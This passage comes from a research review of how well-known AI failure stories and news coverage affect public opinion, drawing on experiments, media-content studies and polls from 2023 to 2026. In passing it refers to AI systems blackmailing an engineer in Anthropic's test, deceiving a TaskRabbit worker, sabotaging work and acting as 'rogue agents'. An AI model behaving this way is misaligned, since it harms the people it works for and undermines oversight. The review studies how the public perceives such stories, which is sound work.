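The fall of 0.42, from the second experiment, is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold about three or four of 69 tests would appear significant even if there were no effects. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce the fall. Of the figures in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after the correction, and it goes against the idea of distraction.

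People were also more concerned about present harms to begin with. In the third experiment, they rated these harms as more likely than existential risks, and thought AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

The question about capability asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which mixes how likely a harm is with what AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this flaw after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The clearest increase in concern about catastrophe is on the mixed question, so it is uncertain whether the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely.

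The experiments don't rule out another kind of distraction. Participants rated each harm separately and didn't have to choose between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have few days for hearings. As the study of American risk coverage suggests, catastrophe stories could still take attention from biased software even if people surveyed about bias remained just as concerned about it.

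The researchers also did not ask people what they thought would cause the harms. Someone can rate bias as a serious present problem and still believe that better data would always fix it, although it would not have fixed the health-cost program. The results therefore give some evidence of which harms people expect after reading a story, but not of whether they expect the cause to be faulty data, a badly chosen goal or a system with aims of its own.

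### Humanlike language and alarming articles

Many distorted retellings describe a system in human terms, as with the hiring engine that "did not like women". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes what people think of AI. The 815 participants were Americans with no background in computer science. Most read three neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

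The humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including views on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two subjects, 12 of the 13 comparisons supported the conclusion that wording had no meaningful effect, and the other was inconclusive.

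This is reassuring about verbs such as "think" and "learn" in ordinary explanations. It is weaker evidence about the standard anecdotes, because the articles were neutral and did not describe an AI doing harm. Readers may react differently when a reporter writes that a model "lashed back", which implies a motive for a threat. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading.

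Presenting an AI as humanlike can affect how people use it. In a small experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people each made 60 choices between giving a mathematics question to a human or to an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI was better at questions that people find hard and worse at easy ones. For half the participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in active sentences. For the others, it was a "black box". By the end, 34% of the first group gave the AI every question, including the easy ones, compared with 15% of the second. The two presentations differed in several ways, so the wording alone may not explain the result.

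Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a set of alarming articles, to check that reading could change opinions at all. They had some reason to expect this, since Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen had reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. One article came from a paper on catastrophic risks, which compared AI to nuclear weapons and mentioned the chatbot Tay. Another was a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The last was Anthropic's own account of the blackmail test. At least one experiment has therefore used the blackmail story, but only alongside other articles.

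The version that people read was fairly accurate. It said that the company was fictional, that the scenarios were artificial, and that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The researchers also tested whether people had understood the articles, including what sort of experiment Anthropic had run, and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine questions wrong. Any effect the story had was therefore not due to readers mistaking the test for a real crime.

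After the alarming articles, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in what safety testing can achieve. The researchers calculated that the answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, the answers were 37 times more probable. Views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same, as did the amount of blame people gave to users and developers.

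This part of the study compared the same people before and after, a weaker design than comparing groups. For most subjects, the researchers also asked different questions the second time. The neutral articles provide a useful check. The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales.

| Subject | Alarming articles | Four sets of neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is more positive) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
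| What safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Confidence in safety testing fell among readers of the alarming articles. The change of questions does not explain the fall, because confidence rose among readers of every neutral set.

The results on loss of control are harder to interpret. Agreement fell slightly after people read the alarming articles, and Hou and colleagues call the result inconclusive. But the statements people rated beforehand were milder (for example, that humans may become too reliant on AI for important decisions) than those they rated afterwards (for example, that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems). That difference alone would probably lower agreement, which fell in every group. It fell least among readers of the alarming articles, which suggests that the articles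 made them more willing to accept the stronger statements. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from the nearest neutral group is only 0.15 points and Hou and colleagues do not report the comparison.

These results do not show how much the blackmail story contributed. The article about Hinton describes an insider who left so that he could speak freely, the kind of event that Kasperson and colleagues expected to cause alarm. The comparison with nuclear weapons could also have caused alarm.

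Anthropic published the blackmail study as an example of what tests can reveal before anyone gets hurt. But people who read about it, along with two other worrying articles, came away with less confidence in testing.

### How the predictions fared

The only standard anecdotes these experiments used were the blackmail test and the sentence about Tay; they left out the boat race, COMPAS and the TaskRabbit worker. The story about biased facial recognition and the reports on benefits algorithms closely resemble the standard anecdotes. None of the researchers set out to test legislators or officials, who hear these stories in different circumstances, often from someone who wants a particular law. The Harvard results suggest that legislators new to the subject might change their views more than those who know it well, but that is a guess based on an audience of book buyers and academics.

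| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: a vivid case makes harm seem more probable, mainly when people cannot observe it themselves | Partly supported | One assistant's sabotage made misconduct by AIs in general seem more likely in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues; nobody compared harms that people can and cannot observe |
| Worry: blackmail and break-ins cause more worry than comic cases | Untested | Nobody compared a frightening case with a funny one |
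| Type: people expect the next failure to resemble the case they know, and overlook other causes | Mixed | Hoes and Gilardi found more concern about the harm in the headlines, but no consistent loss of concern about others; nobody asked about causes |
| Generalisation: one system's failure reduces trust in others | Supported | Longoni and colleagues found it across government agencies, and Manoli and colleagues across AIs in general; neither compared named companies |
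| Persistence: a story's effect outlasts that of a statistic | Untested | Researchers asked for opinions in the same session |
| Correction: an explanation works better than a bare denial | Untested | Nobody corrected a distorted AI story |

The note about different contractors comes closest to testing the last prediction. When readers were given this reason to think one algorithm's failure need not recur elsewhere, the extra distrust of algorithms disappeared. But they saw the note together with the story, before they had formed an opinion, whereas a correction usually arrives months later and has to change an opinion people already hold.

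Researchers could test the effect of these stories directly without much difficulty. They could give one group the blackmail story with its setup and another group the same story without the setup. Other groups could read about the boat, read about COMPAS, or read no story. The researchers could ask everyone how likely a serious AI failure is and what would probably cause it, then ask again a month later. They could then tell the group that read the blackmail story without its setup that the engineer was fictional, and measure how much of the group's alarm remained.

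## What news coverage and opinion polls show

The experiments measured people's opinions minutes after researchers gave them a story to read. In ordinary life, people have to come across the story themselves, and they hear it among many other reports about AI. Studies of press coverage show roughly what people could have heard, and polls show what they believe.

### What the press covers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. They found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. When they compared the model's sorting with their own on 300 harms, it scored 0.90, where 1 would be perfect.

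The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories. One article can count in several columns.

| Country | Jobs, inequality and environment | Misuse by people | Discrimination and toxic content | Safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
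| Australia | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

The last column covers misalignment, but also dangerous capabilities, unexplained decisions and unreliability, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers. Misalignment therefore probably appeared in well under a fifth of the American articles.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives a narrower figure, based on 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the articles, deception and manipulation by people using AI in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%. Existential risks, which include extinction, loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.2%. GPT-4o scored lower on this sorting, at 0.60, and put about 15% of a test sample into a clearly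 wrong category. Such errors probably don't explain the large gap between economic and existential risks, but they may explain the small one between privacy and bias.

Outlets with different politics covered different stories within the same categories, so their readers could use different examples to reach the same conclusion, that AI is biased. In the American part of the six-country study, 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that favoured the left. The left-wing ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

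In their coverage of safety, left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems and weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets.

Both studies have large gaps. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified for the six-country study, because many were behind paywalls or no longer online. Both samples end seven months before the blackmail story. The researchers also counted topics instead of individual stories, so their figures can't show how often the boat race or the Amazon case appeared. If the amount of coverage determines what people expect, Americans should think first of lost jobs and human misuse, and much less often of a system with aims of its own.

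### What Americans say they worry about

Polls from autumn 2026 fit that expectation quite well, although they also show widespread concern about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

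This comparison is useful because it covers the type of risk that worries people as well as how worried they are. Respondents answered after the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and they were still more worried about other people. But the question offered only two causes, so someone who was mainly worried about faulty data, or about a badly chosen goal like the one in the health-cost program, had no suitable answer.

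In a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the same proportion thought this about protecting American workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

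Opinion of AI in general is also more negative than positive. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans said AI's current effect on society was negative, 10% said it was positive, and most said it was mixed. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

People tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports that 40.3% of Americans rated generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures and the like) as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% thought it that risky for themselves. The gap could arise because people learn about the danger mainly from the news rather than from their own experience, or because they are optimistic about their own lives.

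Journalists retell poll results much as they retell anecdotes. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk or worse. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described fear rather than risk in its headline. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used a Politico poll to support the stronger word "terrified," though someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

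### How the wording changes the figures

In spring 2023, 4% to 46% of Americans seemed to take extinction by AI seriously, depending on the poll question.

| Answer | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI will cause extinction, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
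| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled 2,444 Americans that April, noted that people who say they are "concerned" about an event may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In the poll, 72% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Asking for the single most likely cause of human extinction makes the share who appear concerned about AI smaller still, because people who take AI seriously may think nuclear war, which 42% chose, is more likely.

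The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. Earlier in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Rethink Priorities suspected that this phrase made people imagine a hostile machine, but its own poll also offered a wider choice of answers, which may explain part of the gap.

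The same caution applies to the polls of 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. These questions differ, so the results do not mean that belief in extinction nearly tripled over the summer. A person who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could reasonably be concerned about it and still answer that it is unlikely.

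Jain's poll also shows that a belief about extinction may have little effect on someone's politics. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

### What people think will go wrong

Few pollsters ask what people expect an AI failure to look like. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans about this for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, in August 2025, about two months after Anthropic's larger blackmail study. Participants imagined using Waso, an invented chatbot, for an everyday task such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half read only about the task and had to describe something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts, and judged how likely it was.

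When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of their answers described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination (making things up). They rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they encounter when using a chatbot and overlook those that begin with its developers' choices. One participant thought AI was "non biased and fact based", despite a decade of stories about biased systems.

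Before they saw a task, participants explained their opinion of AI's overall effect. Of their answers, 12.8% mentioned job losses, 11.6% the environment and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. These answers are informative because participants weren't given a list of harms to choose from. None of the common answers resembles the well-known stories about AI misalignment.

The study is weak evidence about how people see AI systems with aims of their own, because none of the 12 types of failure it covered was misalignment. Questions about recipes or trivia nights are also unlikely to make people think of AI blackmail. The participants were unusual too, since 93% used generative AI. People who seldom use chatbots have fewer hallucinations to remember and may rely more on the news.

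None of these poll results shows whether people have heard of the boat race, COMPAS, Amazon's hiring tool or the blackmail test, so they cannot link anyone's beliefs to one of those stories. Open questions would show whether anyone gives a story as a reason for worrying. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults about what excited and frightened them about AI. Researchers could search transcripts of this kind for the well-known cases.

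The Associated Press also interviewed people about their answers to its poll. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job, and described a line of self-driving trucks running day and night along a motorway. He was imagining the future of his own trade, and did not mention anything an AI system had already done. One interview can't show what most people think, but it does show that a vivid picture of AI harm need not come from a famous case.

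These polls surveyed the general public or registered voters, not legislators or officials, so they cannot show what policymakers privately believe.

### Does concern rise after a famous story?

Measuring how public opinion has changed requires pollsters to repeat the same question in the same words, and few have done so. Our World in Data (2026), a research site, lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources for studying trends. One is about jobs, and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

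A third YouGov question, closer to the subject, asked adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults chose one of the two most concerned answers (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...*, 2023). When YouGov repeated the question in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults did. A late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes in the same words, found 36%.

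Concern therefore fell while the TaskRabbit story was spreading. It might have fallen further without the story. The first poll also came a few weeks after OpenAI published the story, too late to measure any immediate effect. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the story greatly increased public fear of extinction.

All three polls came before the blackmail story. Later figures show a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

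A story that alarmed everyone who heard it should have raised concern in both groups. The coverage studies give no sign that liberals heard more such stories, since right-wing outlets wrote about existential risk more often than left-wing ones did, at least until October 2024. Cues from politicians are a better explanation. Most members of Congress who called for urgent action after Coxon's warning were Democrats, while President Trump opposed slowing AI down.

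The timing of the split only loosely supports this explanation. When Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 AI concerns in October 2025, political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so wording may explain part of the contrast.

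### Jobs, use of AI and expert warnings

Quinnipiac's other questions show change over time more clearly. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that more Americans expected harm from AI in March 2026 than in April 2025. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) gives the figures on jobs.

| Belief | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
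|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | – |
| AI may make my own job obsolete (workers) | 21% | 30% | – |

The blackmail story appeared between the first two polls, so it could have contributed to the 11-point rise in expected harm. But fear for jobs rose 14 points over the same period, and more people were trying AI themselves. The share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%, according to TechSpot (2026). Expected harm did not rise between the March and September polls, although the break-ins and Coxon's resignation happened in that period. A question about daily life may not capture fear of catastrophe, but the result shows that these events did not worsen every opinion of AI.

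Other polling suggests that opinion had grown more negative before September. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in early 2026 that employed Democrats were more likely than employed Republicans to worry about losing work or hours to AI (50% versus 32%).

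The link between using AI and being concerned about it is less simple. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. But in Li and colleagues' study, people who used generative AI had a much better opinion of its effects than those who didn't. Heavy users may find AI helpful now but still fear how it could develop.

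These differences are the best hint in the polls that hearing more about AI makes people more afraid of extinction, and stories may be part of what they hear. But people interested in AI also read arguments and forecasts, and they differ from others in age and occupation. Rethink Priorities found that younger adults were more likely to expect extinction, so the differences could partly reflect the age of people who use AI.

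The timing of the September polls fits insiders' warnings better than the older anecdotes. Quinnipiac presented its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". It compared its figure for daily life with March's but gave no earlier figure for human survival, so the 73% doesn't measure how much the warnings changed opinion. The warnings also came within weeks of the break-ins and during an election campaign, and a single poll can't separate the effects of the three.

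### What a trend line can hide

A national poll can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of adults hear about the blackmail test and that it makes one in ten of them concerned. National concern would rise by 3 points, but the margin of error for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is more than 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a pollster would need to survey more than 4,000 people before the story and another 4,000 after it. Most of the polls described here were much smaller.

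An average can also hide changes within the population. In YouGov's polling, liberals moved by 19 points and conservatives by one, so the national average would show a moderate change that neither group experienced. A story could also frighten some people and make others dismiss the subject, leaving the average unchanged.

A visible rise in concern would also be hard to interpret. Polls that survey different people each time show whether overall concern has changed, but not who changed their mind or what they had read beforehand. Pollsters could learn more by surveying the same people every month and asking which stories they had heard. Even then, people who are already worried may pay more attention to alarming stories.
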